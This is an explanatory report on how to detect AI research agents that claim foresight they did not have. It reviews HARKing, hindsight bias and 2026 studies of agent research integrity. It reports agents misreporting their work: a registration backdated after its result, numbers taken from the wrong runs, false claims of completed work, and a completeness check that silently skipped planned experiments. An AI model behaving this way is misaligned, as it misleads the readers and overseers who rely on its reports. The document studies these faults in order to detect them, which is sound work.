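# Detecting When AI Research Agents Claim Foresight They Did Not Have

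## What it means for an agent to claim foresight it did not have

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans experiments, runs them through software tools and writes up the results. It may also read papers, propose hypotheses and write the code to test them. A language model does the reasoning, and a surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. People steer these agents to varying degrees. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a system with two modes. In one, a scientist edits and selects the hypotheses. In the other, called "autonomous", the agent pursues whatever its hypothesis generator proposes.

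A foresight claim is any statement, in a log or a report, that a hypothesis, prediction or plan existed before the author knew the result. Research reports often make such claims with phrases like "we hypothesized that", "as predicted" or "in line with our registered plan". Readers give a finding more weight when they believe someone predicted it, so a false foresight claim makes the finding look stronger than it is.

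An agent's run leaves many records that a checker can use. The agent usually writes a plan at the start, and the harness normally keeps a transcript, which is the sequence of the agent's messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Version-control software keeps a history of the code. On long runs, the agent also writes itself summaries, because the model cannot take in the whole transcript at once. At the end, it writes a report and sometimes a self-assessment, in which it answers questions about how it did the work. The system in *DiscoveryAgent* keeps checkpoints, code, logs and a plain-language memory report, and a scientist can query all of these through separate "audit agents". The transcript grows as the run proceeds, whereas the model writes the report and the self-assessment after it has the results.

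In an invented example, an agent has to test a data filter, a program that removes low-quality web pages before a language model trains on them. It writes in its plan that "filtering should reduce error at every model size". The agent trains models of four sizes, with and without the filter, and finds that the filter helps the two smaller models and hurts the two larger ones. It then writes, "As we hypothesized, filtering helps small models but deprives large ones of useful variety." Every number in the report is correct, and the explanation may be too, but "As we hypothesized" is false because the agent had predicted that filtering would help at every size.

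It is realistic for an agent to start out expecting gains everywhere. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 26 language models the puzzles behind recent preprints and asked for hypotheses. The human researchers had predicted the absence of an expected effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. Early hypotheses also tend to be inaccurate. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites benchmark work in which models given only a topic and a research question produced hypotheses that strayed from the eventual conclusion, and came closer only as the researchers supplied experimental detail. A supposedly prior hypothesis that fits a surprising result in every detail should therefore be checked.

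### Four faults

An agent can overstate its foresight in at least four ways, and they call for different checks.

1. It dates a hypothesis too early. The idea came after the result and the report places it before. "As we hypothesized" in the filter case is this fault.
2. It dates a registration document too early. A preregistration is a dated record of hypotheses and analysis plans that the author makes before anyone can see the results. Suppose the agent creates a file named "preregistration" once the runs have finished and puts the previous day's date at the top. The contents may even match what it had planned. The date is still false, and readers treat a registration as proof in a way they do not treat a stray phrase.
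3. It reports a weak expectation as a confident one. Suppose the plan had included the remark that the benefit might possibly reverse at larger sizes, and the report has "we predicted that large models would lose". The date is right and the strength is wrong.
4. It drops the predictions that failed. Suppose the plan held eight predictions about the filter and two came true. A report that mentions those two and omits the other six need not contain a single false sentence, and the agent still comes out looking prescient.

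A backdated claim is a foresight claim that gives an idea or document an earlier date than its real one, so the term covers only the first two items.

Overstated confidence is the hardest of these to detect without a recorded probability. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol in which the agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis when it proposes it and another when it has finished with it. The opening probabilities of hypotheses that ended up supported, refuted or dormant largely overlapped, while the final ones separated cleanly. The opening probabilities therefore did little to predict which hypotheses would survive, and an agent that wrote its report from its final beliefs would appear to have judged them better at the start than it had. The agent states these probabilities itself, and it is an open question whether they measure anything like belief. That hardly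 matters for checking a report, because the report's wording can still be compared with the opening probability.

Forming a hypothesis after seeing the data is acceptable in itself, and science benefits greatly from it. Hollenbeck and Wright (2017), in *Harking, Sharking, and Tharking*, see no justification ever for doing it secretly in a paper's introduction, but they think doing it transparently in the discussion section makes research more effective. The agent with the data filter could have written that it expected gains at every model size, that the two larger models got worse, and that it thought of lost variety as an explanation afterwards. The findings would be the same, and readers would know what to test next.

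An agent can make a false claim of foresight without lying. The early part of its transcript may have dropped out of the model's context, and the agent may fill the gap with a stock phrase from the papers it was trained on. Another agent may still have the original plan in context and write the opposite. Calling the second case deception requires some reason to think the system was trying to mislead the reader, which a log does not show directly. A checker can identify any of the four faults without settling that question, or whether language models can lie at all, because each fault is a mismatch between a statement and a record: the first appearance of an idea, the creation time of a file, the wording of an expectation, or the full list of predictions.

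### The human precedents

Researchers were doing this long before there were agents. The name for it is HARKing, hypothesizing after the results are known. Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis based on or informed by one's results as if one had held it beforehand. Rubin (2017), in *When Does HARKing Hurt?*, sorts Kerr's varieties into three. CHARKing is constructing a new hypothesis out of the results. RHARKing is retrieving one from the older literature once the results are in. SHARKing is suppressing a hypothesis that failed. (Hollenbeck and Wright use "Sharking" for secret HARKing, which is a different thing, so the word is best avoided without a definition.)

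In the filter case, an agent that invents the story about useful variety is CHARKing. If it searches for an old paper that predicted the pattern and puts it in the introduction, it is RHARKing, and if it deletes "every model size", it is SHARKing as well. Adding and deleting usually happen together, because a new hypothesis is awkward to present alongside the one it replaced. Rubin's three types don't cover the misdated document or the inflated confidence.

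Rubin tabulates six surveys of researchers, most of which asked whether respondents had ever reported an unexpected finding as one they had predicted. Across the six, between 27% and 58% said yes, with a mean of 43%. The lowest figure comes from John, Loewenstein and Prelec's survey of American psychologists. According to *Questionable Research Practices*, an account of that survey, it went to 5,964 people and 2,155 answered, so nearly two thirds did not respond. Rubin thinks the rates are probably too low, since people underreport what they expect others to disapprove of. The rates also count anyone who has done it at least once, so they don't show what share of papers contain it.

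Rubin reports that Mazzola and Deuling compared 215 journal articles with 127 unpublished dissertations in industrial and organizational psychology, and found a higher percentage of supported hypotheses in the articles. Rubin interprets the gap as HARKing on the way to publication, but some of it could equally come from journals rejecting papers whose hypotheses failed.

People also misremember their own predictions in good faith. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked Israeli students to put probabilities on fifteen possible outcomes of each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as whether Nixon would meet Mao at least once. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall those probabilities, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and then to say which outcomes they believed had happened. About three quarters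 of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had occurred. The share was 67% when the two sessions were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three to six months apart. On a line fitted to the median answers for these events, an original 20% corresponds to a remembered 61%. The effect was much weaker for events that students believed had not happened, with 57% erring in the expected direction, which is within what chance would produce.

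This is hindsight bias, in which knowing how something turned out raises one's estimate of how foreseeable it was. Telling people to discount what they know does not reliably remove it. In an earlier experiment that Fischhoff and Beyth summarize, people who knew an outcome and tried to answer as if they did not still answered more like those who knew. In a later paper, *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome in hindsight and then had to give a foresight judgment lowered their average estimate from about 59% to 49%, so some correction on request is possible. But in another later paper, *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' memory of their own expectations, which is what matters for foresight claims, shifted toward the outcome even while their ratings of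 how foreseeable and inevitable it had been went down.

None of these figures transfers to AI agents, because a language model is not a person and an agent's first forecast may be recorded word for word in its transcript, while a student in 1972 had to rely on memory. The figures do show that people can falsely claim foresight without being dishonest.

### Why the date matters

Suppose the data filter does nothing at all. The agent compares four model sizes on five benchmarks, which makes twenty comparisons, and it counts a difference as a finding when chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Each comparison then has a 95% chance of correctly turning up nothing. If the twenty are independent, the chance of at least one "finding" is

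$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

An agent that reports the lucky comparison as its hypothesis shows the reader a 5% risk of a false alarm where the real risk was 64%. A reader who knew about all twenty could make allowance for them, for instance by demanding a threshold of 0.25% for each, which brings the overall risk back to just under 5%. A reader who sees one comparison and the words "as we hypothesized" has nothing to correct with. (Comparisons that share models are not independent. The overlap typically pulls the 64% down, though it can never fall below the 5% of a single test.)

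The number of possible explanations grows in the same way. If the filter may help or hurt at each of four model sizes, there are sixteen possible patterns. Eight of them fit a simple story about size, in which the filter always helps, always hurts, or switches once between the two as models grow. If each direction were a coin flip, noise would produce one of these eight patterns half the time, and a fluent language model can supply a reason for any of them.

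This is why researchers distinguish confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses fixed in advance, from exploratory research, which draws its hypotheses from patterns in the data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) applies different standards of inference to the two. Confirmatory tests can be given the ordinary statistical reading, while an exploratory finding is a candidate for the next test. Vaccaro is writing about experiments in which AI systems are the subjects, but the argument rests on the cost of running experiments, so it also applies to research by AI agents. Studies on people leave the researcher many choices but are expensive to rerun, while standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun but fix most of the choices. Experiments with AI agents are cheap to rerun and leave the choices open. In a simulation of anchoring, the pull that an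 arbitrary number exerts on a later estimate, Vaccaro varied the model, the prompts, the treatment of outliers and other settings across 2,430 combinations. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reached any result in that range by choosing which combination to report.

### The view that the date does not matter

Many philosophers would reply that how strongly data support a hypothesis cannot depend on which came first. This dispute is called prediction versus accommodation, where accommodation means fitting a theory to facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts that John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar", and that John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes also explained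 why people believe in it. In his view, someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has an independent reason for it, and that reason adds the support, so a mere guess gains nothing from being made early.

Some conclusions need no foresight. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo in which someone computes the average test score of a class, then "hypothesizes" that the average is that number. The hypothesis comes straight from the data and could hardly be wrong. In the filter case, the claim that error went up on the largest model is as reliable as the measurement, whatever the agent expected. Foresight starts to matter when the agent explains the increase or makes a forecast about a fifth, larger model.

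*The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) applies the argument directly to HARKing. A researcher might find that students who ate an apple a day were in a better mood, and only then learn from the literature that vitamin C improves mood and that apples are rich in it. The researcher's paper presents the hypothesis as if it had come first. Rubin says readers are then wrong about when the hypothesis was formed, but they can still judge how plausible the vitamin C argument is without the new result, and then raise or lower that judgment in light of the result. Kerr had considered this defence and doubted that anyone who knows the result can reconstruct an unbiased starting probability. Rubin replies that hindsight may distort private hunches, but anyone can inspect the published reasoning.

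That answer is a good one where respectable reasons are scarce. The usual picture of HARKing is a marksman who shoots at a barn and then paints the target around the bullet hole. In the 2017 paper, Rubin compares RHARKing to dusting off the wall and finding that the bullet landed inside a target somebody else had painted years before. That target is independent of the shot, but if old targets cover the wall, finding one around the hole is weak evidence of good aim. A model that has trained on much of the published literature has a great many existing hypotheses to choose from, though how many depends on the field.

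Rubin's position does not excuse the agent in the filter case. Rubin (2017) argues that researchers should always label hypotheses they built from their results, and that suppressing a failed hypothesis is harmless only if it was poorly tested and has no bearing on the conclusions. The hypothesis "gains at every model size" was tested directly and bears on everything the agent concluded.

Many defenders of prediction now hold weak predictivism, the view that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that matters. They have mostly given up the idea that an early date matters in itself. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, argues for weak predictivism with coin tosses. One person watches 99 tosses, reads them back and adds that the 100th will be heads. Another writes down all 100 tosses in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right.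 Almost everyone would trust only the second, who evidently has some method. A guesser gets 99 tosses right with probability $1/2^{99}$, so even if we began by giving the second person a one-in-a-billion chance of having a reliable method, the odds that they have one are now above $10^{20}$ to 1. Reading back old tosses is equally easy with or without a method, so it doesn't change the odds that the first person has one.

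The same calculation gives a smaller factor for the data filter. Someone who guesses "helps" or "hurts" at random for four sizes gets the whole pattern right one time in sixteen, so predicting the pattern in advance can multiply the odds that the agent's judgment is reliable by up to sixteen. Writing the same sentence after seeing the results leaves those odds unchanged. A false claim of foresight therefore inflates the agent's reputation as well as confidence in the hypothesis, and people will rely on that reputation when they decide which of the agent's next ideas to fund.

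On this view, the date of a prediction is mostly a proxy for how much freedom the author had to search and adjust. Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in a data set along with the pattern. Someone who could see every alternative the agent tried and every adjustment it made would have much less use for the date. Douglas and Magnus, in *State of the field*, point out that prediction stays useful to scientists because they never have such a complete view. An agent's transcript could come closer to one than any human laboratory notebook, provided that nothing is missing from the transcript. The checker therefore has to establish both when the agent fixed its prediction and how many others it had tried.

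### What counts as "before"

Douglas and Magnus also describe a scientist who secretly runs an experiment, fits a theory to the outcome, publicly predicts that outcome and then runs the experiment again. The prediction comes before the public experiment, but it is worthless because the scientist had already seen the result. To count as foresight, a prediction has to be made before first access, the moment when its author could first have seen the result.

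Research agents tend to get first access to results before the final table is produced, because training runs print interim error figures. In the filter case, the agent could have compared filtered and unfiltered models as soon as both had printed a few lines, perhaps hours before the runs ended. The small models would also normally finish well before the large ones. If the agent writes a sentence about the large models after seeing the small ones, that sentence can still be a prediction, but the agent already has some of the relevant evidence. The test is what the agent could have read, since it may not be possible to tell from a transcript what the model used.

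The comparison also requires knowing when the prediction was written, which a hash can help establish. A hash is a short fingerprint that a standard program computes from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and the hash does not reveal the file's contents. A matching hash shows that the file has not changed but not when it was written, so someone outside the run must have received the hash at a known time. An author who publishes the hash of a prediction before first access makes a commitment. The prediction can stay private until the results are in, and nobody, including the author, can alter it unnoticed.

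## What is known about agents misdating their own predictions

In at least one research project run by an AI agent, a preregistration claimed to predate a result that it actually followed. How often agents do this is unknown, because one project is not enough to estimate a rate, and the most closely related experiments measure only whether agents revise their hypotheses at all or whether knowing an outcome changes the probability a model gives for it.

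### A registration written after its result

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a series of studies on how well language models check the code, results and data that other models produce. A research agent, Anthropic's Claude working in the coding tool Claude Code, designed and ran the studies, analysed the data and wrote the reports under Dong's direction. The project kept its files in a version-controlled repository. The project's rules required the hypotheses, main outcome and stopping rule of every study that called a model to be registered before the first call.

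The project broke the rule for one analysis by registering it a day after computing the comparison and committing the result to the repository. The registration document incorrectly listed the registration as coming first. Dong has since withdrawn the document, and the analysis now counts as unregistered.

The analysis tested the hypothesis that bugs missed by an AI auditor tend to involve behavior that the program's written specification leaves undecided, so that a reader of the specification could hardly have known the code was wrong. A separate model judged 43 of 68 entries for missed bugs to be undecided in this way, compared with 23 of 53 entries for caught bugs. The difference is 19.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 38.1.

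The project could honestly have claimed some foresight, because an earlier amendment to its plans had fixed the method of the main comparison. The amendment did not cover three additions. The first removed eleven bugs that appeared in both groups because the groups defined "caught" differently, which raised the difference to 23.3 points. The second left out cases where the rater gave no definite answer. The third compared the result with the 54.2-point difference from an earlier, faulty version of the rating sheet. An accurate document would have cited the amendment for the main comparison and called the additions exploratory.

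A rule that really was set beforehand worked well in the same analysis. The project had preregistered a limit of one third on "cannot tell" answers. On the faulty sheet, 42 of the 53 entries for caught bugs included no failing input, and the rater answered "cannot tell" to all 42. The limit excluded the 54.2-point figure, the one most favorable to the hypothesis.

Two amendments in the studies of scientific results and data were also late. Amendments were supposed to enter the repository before the steps they governed, but one entered together with the rebuilt test items it governed, and the other entered after two pilot readings it governed. Dong lists both as errata and does not report that either was backdated, so they are much milder cases than the withdrawn registration.

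Dong does not say who noticed the false chronology. A likely candidate is the project's reviewer, GPT-6 Astra, a model from a different company that had access to the raw records and instructions to check every sentence against them. Among the reasons for refused approvals, Dong mentions "a registration whose chronology its own repository contradicted", which may be the withdrawn document. But Dong counts it among overstatements "away from our own interest", an odd description of a false claim of foresight, so it may be a different one. Outsiders can't check yet, because Dong plans to release the repository, including the registrations and the full reviews, with a later version of the paper.

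The reason for the document's error is also unknown. The agent may have lost track of the order of its work, used the standard wording of a registration without checking whether it applied, or tried to make the analysis look better. Dong publishes no transcript of the document being written and does not explicitly say that the agent wrote it, though the division of labour makes that likely.

One false registration among more than a dozen studies does not establish a rate of several percent, because the studies share an agent, a supervisor and a repository. The project was also unusual in ways that could bias an estimate in either direction. It had registrations to misdate, which most agent projects probably do not, and a reviewer went over each report between three and 21 times, so it was in a better position than most to discover its own mistakes. Even so, the main text mentions only that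 two analyses lacked advance registration, and the false document appears in an appendix. The other unregistered analysis re-graded old findings under new rules, and Dong labels it exploratory, which is all that such an analysis needs. Similar misdating could easily go unnoticed in projects that keep fewer records.

### Whether the agent had a prediction at all

An agent has to form a hypothesis before it can misdate one. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) examined how agents form and test hypotheses in more than 25,000 runs. They paired three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120b) with two kinds of harness on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. In others, the agent had to choose its own tests to work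 out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution.

The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in the transcripts as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction, judging a conclusion, updating a belief or committing to an answer. The model also marked which steps depended on which, so that the researchers could search for patterns such as a hypothesis with no test attached.

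In 53% of transcripts, the agent stated a hypothesis without designing an experiment to test it, and the share was 63% in the domains that depended most on hypotheses. In 68% of transcripts, the agent gathered a result and did not use it. In 71%, it never updated a belief. The agent revised a belief in response to contradicting evidence in only 26% of transcripts.

These habits affect foresight claims in different ways. If the agent never tested a hypothesis, "we predicted this" may have the right date without describing a test that the prediction passed. If the agent never wrote down an expectation, "as predicted" in its report has no support, whatever the date. Runs in which the agent changed its mind are the most exposed to backdating, because they contain an old and a new expectation, and the agent can report the new one as the old. The invented data-filter agent is an example.

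In 65% of transcripts, the agent formed hypotheses from evidence it had already collected. Before counting such a hypothesis as a prediction, a checker has to find a later test of it.

The percentages call for some caution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling and was also one of the three models studied, and a different labeller might distinguish "evidence" from "test" differently. The shares also describe what agents did while they worked, not how they would describe it in a report. The models are also old by now. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models and found that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened.

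Some evidence suggests these habits are hard to change. Stronger models in the sample stated more hypotheses and gathered more evidence, but connected the two in much the same way as weaker models did. The habits also persisted when the researchers gave agents nearly complete transcripts of successful earlier runs. However, the sample included only three models, so these results are weak evidence about the agents people use today.

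### What knowing the result does to a model's probabilities

An agent with an accurate record of its expectations might still misreport them if learning the result changes what seems to have been likely. Psychologists study this with two designs. In the memory design, people make a prediction, learn the outcome, then try to recall what they predicted, as the students in the Nixon study did. In the hypothetical design, people who know the outcome say what they would have predicted, and the researcher compares their answers with those of people who do not know it. Participants in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* showed hindsight bias under both designs in a single experiment.

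An agent writing up its own results is like a participant in a memory-design study of hindsight bias, who learns the outcome and then tries to recall an earlier prediction. Experiments on language models have mostly used something closer to the hypothetical design, in which participants who know the outcome say what they would have predicted without it.

Matsuura and colleagues (2026) studied hindsight bias in models' medical judgements in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning*. According to Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, the models' judgements shifted when they saw a patient's complete timeline. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, describes the shifts as consistent with hindsight. Neither Nakayashiki nor Jhang reports how large the shifts were.

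A shift like this can be legitimate, since a model given later blood tests ought to be more confident in the diagnosis. It becomes a fault when the question is what a doctor could have concluded earlier. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to tell these cases apart. A system receives a hospital patient's complete objective record and its own earlier decisions, and must give its decision for a particular point in the past. A separate check records "hindsight reliance" if that decision explicitly relies on evidence that was not available at that point. The check doesn't require guessing what influenced the model, but it misses any influence that isn't stated in the decision.

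Human researchers make the same mistake. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* cites a review of 92 studies that tried to predict events during a hospital stay. Of these, 37 made their predictions using diagnosis codes that hospitals finalized only after the patient had gone home.

Earlier work on language models tested judgements about other people. Nakayashiki reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of how hindsight affects judgements of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in language models than in people. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) included a hindsight test that gave the model a verbal description of independent evaluators' assessment and asked what they had estimated. If knowing the true value shifted the model's answer toward it, the test counted that as bias. Both studies are old enough that Queen and Zou's warning applies,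 and neither asked a model about its own expectations.

Jhang's experiment comes closer and uses models from 2026. It has 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. An invented item of the same type might describe a full glass at the edge of a table and a cat in the room, with "the glass falls" and "the cat goes to sleep" as outcomes. In one condition the model gives the probability of an outcome without knowing what happened. In another it learns that the outcome occurred, and has to set this aside and reconstruct a prediction "from the situation alone". If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the foresight probabilities for the two outcomes and $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the reconstructed ones, the shift is

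$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(H_1 - F_1) + (H_2 - F_2)\right].$$

Ordinary hindsight bias would make $b$ positive. Jhang preregistered a test for a positive shift only, in four configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting. In all four, $b$ was negative, with upper statistical bounds from −0.3 to −2.4 percentage points, so the models gave slightly lower probabilities after learning that the outcome had happened. Jhang treats these negative shifts as descriptive.

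Without the instruction to set the outcome aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave probabilities 3.9 points higher, and Gemini at the high setting gave probabilities 0.9 points higher. Asking Gemini at the high setting for five weighted estimates instead of one raised $b$ by a little over four points. All of these shifts were smaller than five points, which Jhang had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. They were also much smaller than the shifts in the Nixon study, but that comparison is loose because the Nixon study tested memory.

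This is encouraging, but it does not show that agents' reports are free of hindsight bias. Jhang's experiment put each question to the model in a separate call with no memory of the others, so no model had to recall a prediction it had made. Nor had any model spent hours on an experiment that turned out differently from its plan. The instruction also practically spells out the right behaviour, and an agent writing a report usually gets no such reminder. Jhang adds that the items are public, so the models may have seen them in training. That problem is worse with real events, because a model may already know the outcome. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) found that models' statements about whether they knew or guessed an answer are unreliable.

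### How an outcome gets into an agent's notes

Outcomes can also affect the notes that a long-running agent writes to itself. Nakayashiki tested this in 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records. Each task offered two tools and a log of hundreds of runs in which one tool had been clearly more reliable. A scripted agent picked the more reliable tool, and the experimenter set the run to either succeed or fail by bad luck. A model then wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model saw the log, the last result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

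After an unlucky failure, agents chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time when the lesson from that failure was in memory, and 0.4% of the time when an irrelevant note replaced it. Both groups saw the same log and the same failure, so the lesson caused the difference. The effect was much smaller when the log stated that failures were independent of each other. The larger effect without that statement is partly reasonable, since a recent failure may then be a sign that something has broken. When a bad choice succeeded by luck, the lesson hardly affected the next choice.

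Adding three sentences that told the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single neutral instruction after both successes and failures, with an explicit option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. The original instruction after a failure had asked the writer to explain why the run failed and how to prevent it. Nakayashiki suggests that this may have pushed the model to find fault with a sound decision, but did not test that explanation.

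Six of the eleven models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, carried the bad luck into their next choice. The effect was small or absent in the five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also among the models that showed no upward shift in Jhang's experiment. The two studies ran it under different settings, but a model can apparently give unbiased probabilities when asked and still write notes that are influenced by the outcome. The notes are the greater worry for a checker, because an agent whose original plan has dropped out of context may use them to reconstruct what it expected. However, Nakayashiki measured the next choice and did not ask the models what they had believed before.

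### The missing experiment

None of these studies asks an agent what it had predicted and scores the answer against a recorded prediction. An experiment that did so could go like this:

1. The agent plans a study and writes down a probability for each possible result. The experimenter keeps a copy that the agent cannot change.
2. The experimenter returns a result chosen at random, so that the same expectations meet a confirming result in some runs and a contradicting one in others. A comparison group has to describe its expectations before it gets any result.
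3. The agent writes its report, and then answers a direct question about what it expected.
4. A scorer matches each foresight claim to the stored copy and counts false dates, inflated confidence and failed predictions that have disappeared.

The comparison group is needed because an agent may misreport its expectations for reasons unrelated to the result, such as losing its plan. Only the extra error in the groups that saw a result would be evidence of hindsight. Running the experiment twice would also be useful, once with the original plan still in the agent's context and once with only the agent's summary of it. If the errors appeared only in the second version, keeping the plan in context would be a simple remedy. If they also appeared in the first, the agent would be contradicting a plan it could still read.

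Rarer faults take more runs to detect. If agents backdated a claim in one report out of twenty, 59 independent runs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, because $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. If they did so in one report out of a hundred, it would take about 300 runs. This should be affordable if the experimenter supplies the results instead of paying for real training runs. Nakayashiki's experiment also used assigned outcomes, and its roughly 124,000 model calls cost $543. A full report takes far more computation than the choice between two tools in that experiment, but even at $10 a run, 300 runs would cost $3,000.

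## How often agents' research reports misstate the work

Until someone runs that experiment, a checker has to base expectations about misdated hypotheses on studies of other kinds of misstatement. Several studies from 2026 measured whether agents had done the work they described, whether the numbers in their papers matched the logs, and whether claimed improvements held up. Agents often did badly on all three.

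### Papers on open scientific problems

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Ten scientists, nearly all with past or present ties to US national laboratories, proposed the follow-ups from their own unpublished ideas. One follow-up was to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. About half the follow-ups were exploratory like this one, so the agent first had to decide which experiment would answer the question.

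Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, plus a specification listing every condition the follow-up had to meet. Agents had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, repeating this until it judged the submission complete or reached five rounds. It then handed in a paper, the code and the execution logs.

Open problems have no answer key, so Lee and colleagues graded the submissions with rubrics, which here are lists of narrow questions. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics from the scientists' criteria, and the scientists reviewed and edited the drafts. The answers decide whether a submission passes three gates:

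1. Integrity: the work contains no fabrication and no claims that the records fail to support.
2. Completeness: the paper, code and required records are all there.
3. Sufficiency: the work meets the standard the scientist set for a successful follow-up.

Another model, GPT-6 Astra, judged each submission by answering every question four times. A submission passed a question if at least three of the four answers were passes, and it passed a gate only if it passed every question in that gate.

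None of the 135 submissions passed all three gates. Of these, 114 failed the integrity gate, only one was complete, and none met the scientist's standard. The 21 that passed the integrity gate came from three agents: GPT-6 Astra (11 of its 15 papers), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4).

The integrity failure rate of 84% is the share of papers with at least one fault, not the share of claims that are false. Even the weakest agent passed 54% of the integrity questions. If papers had to pass only 90% of the questions, 31 would pass instead of 21. But six of the agents had no paper that reached 90%, so an isolated error in each paper does not explain their results.

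Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity faults into seven overlapping categories:

| Fault | Papers with the fault, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Paper and code do not match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 |
| False claims of completed work | 68 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 |
| Misleading comparisons or conclusions | 21 |
| Misreported baseline results | 15 |
| Hard-coded results presented as computed | 2 |

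The 114 failing papers averaged 2.7 of these categories each, so the faults tend to come together.

No category specifically covers hypotheses or predictions. The closest to a timing fault is the misuse of held-out data, which researchers set aside to test a finished method on examples that were not used to develop it. An agent that consults this data during development has seen the result before settling on its method. If its paper then presents the final test as a fresh one, it implies foresight that the agent did not have. However, Lee and colleagues counted misuse of the data, not the papers' claims about the order of events.

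The records required at the completeness gate could include a timestamped plan file written before the evaluation runs, logs for each training run, or a list of attempts. The judge found the required files or records inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions, but that total does not separate plan files from the other records. A missing plan is also not a false claim about a plan, though it leaves a checker with nothing to compare the report against. An agent that wrote its plan late and misdated it might have failed at this gate or under "false claims of completed work", and the published totals would not distinguish it from other failures.

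In one transcript that Lee and colleagues read by hand, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but the script that launched the experiments included these families at only one setting. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished, and this program took its list of runs from the launch script instead of the plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. The agent's later reviews relied on the same program. An agent in this position could write "we ran all planned experiments" and cite a successful check, and a reader could find the error only by checking the original plan.

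The judge was fairly consistent. Its four verdicts on integrity were unanimous for 86.5% of 52 test submissions, compared with 69.2% when Claude Opus 5.5 was the judge. Its accuracy is harder to establish. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess papers by three of the agents without knowing which agent had written each one. The rubric verdicts agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments on whether a paper had met its goal, and with about 83% of the other major weaknesses that the scientists raised and the rubrics covered. No question to the scientists was specifically about integrity, so their answers are only indirect evidence that the 114 failure verdicts are correct.

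### Real numbers from the wrong run

Integrity failures in this benchmark usually involved misreported results rather than invented ones. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 540 of the judge's gradings, four for each submission, and labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run from the one the paper described. In the data-filter example, an equivalent error would be reporting the second-largest model's error as the largest model's.

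Alfaqeeh and colleagues report that agents almost never failed the rubric items for overt cheating, such as hard-coded values or leaked test data. That claim seems a little strong for leaked data, given the 23 papers in the table above, unless the two teams defined the category differently.

Searching the agent's files for a reported number, the most obvious automatic check, would have missed between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers in the labelled sample. Searching the transcript to check a foresight claim has the same weakness, because it will also find an explanation that the agent thought of only after seeing the result.

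Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter program that certifies a number only if the surrounding text also points to the right source. Human annotators agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But it certified only about a quarter of the claims, and the annotators could trace most of the rest. Failing to find a number's source is therefore weak evidence that the number is wrong. Similarly, a checker who finds no record of an early prediction has reason to discount the claim as unsupported, but should allow that the records may be incomplete.

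The same team also tested how much the integrity verdicts depend on the judge. They had a model from a different company grade 30 of the submissions with the same rubrics and instructions. It ranked the companies' agents in the same order as the original judge but passed twice as many papers. A sample of 30 cannot establish that this holds for the whole benchmark, but if it did, about 93 papers would fail on integrity instead of 114, which is still more than two thirds of the total.

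### Reviews that skipped files

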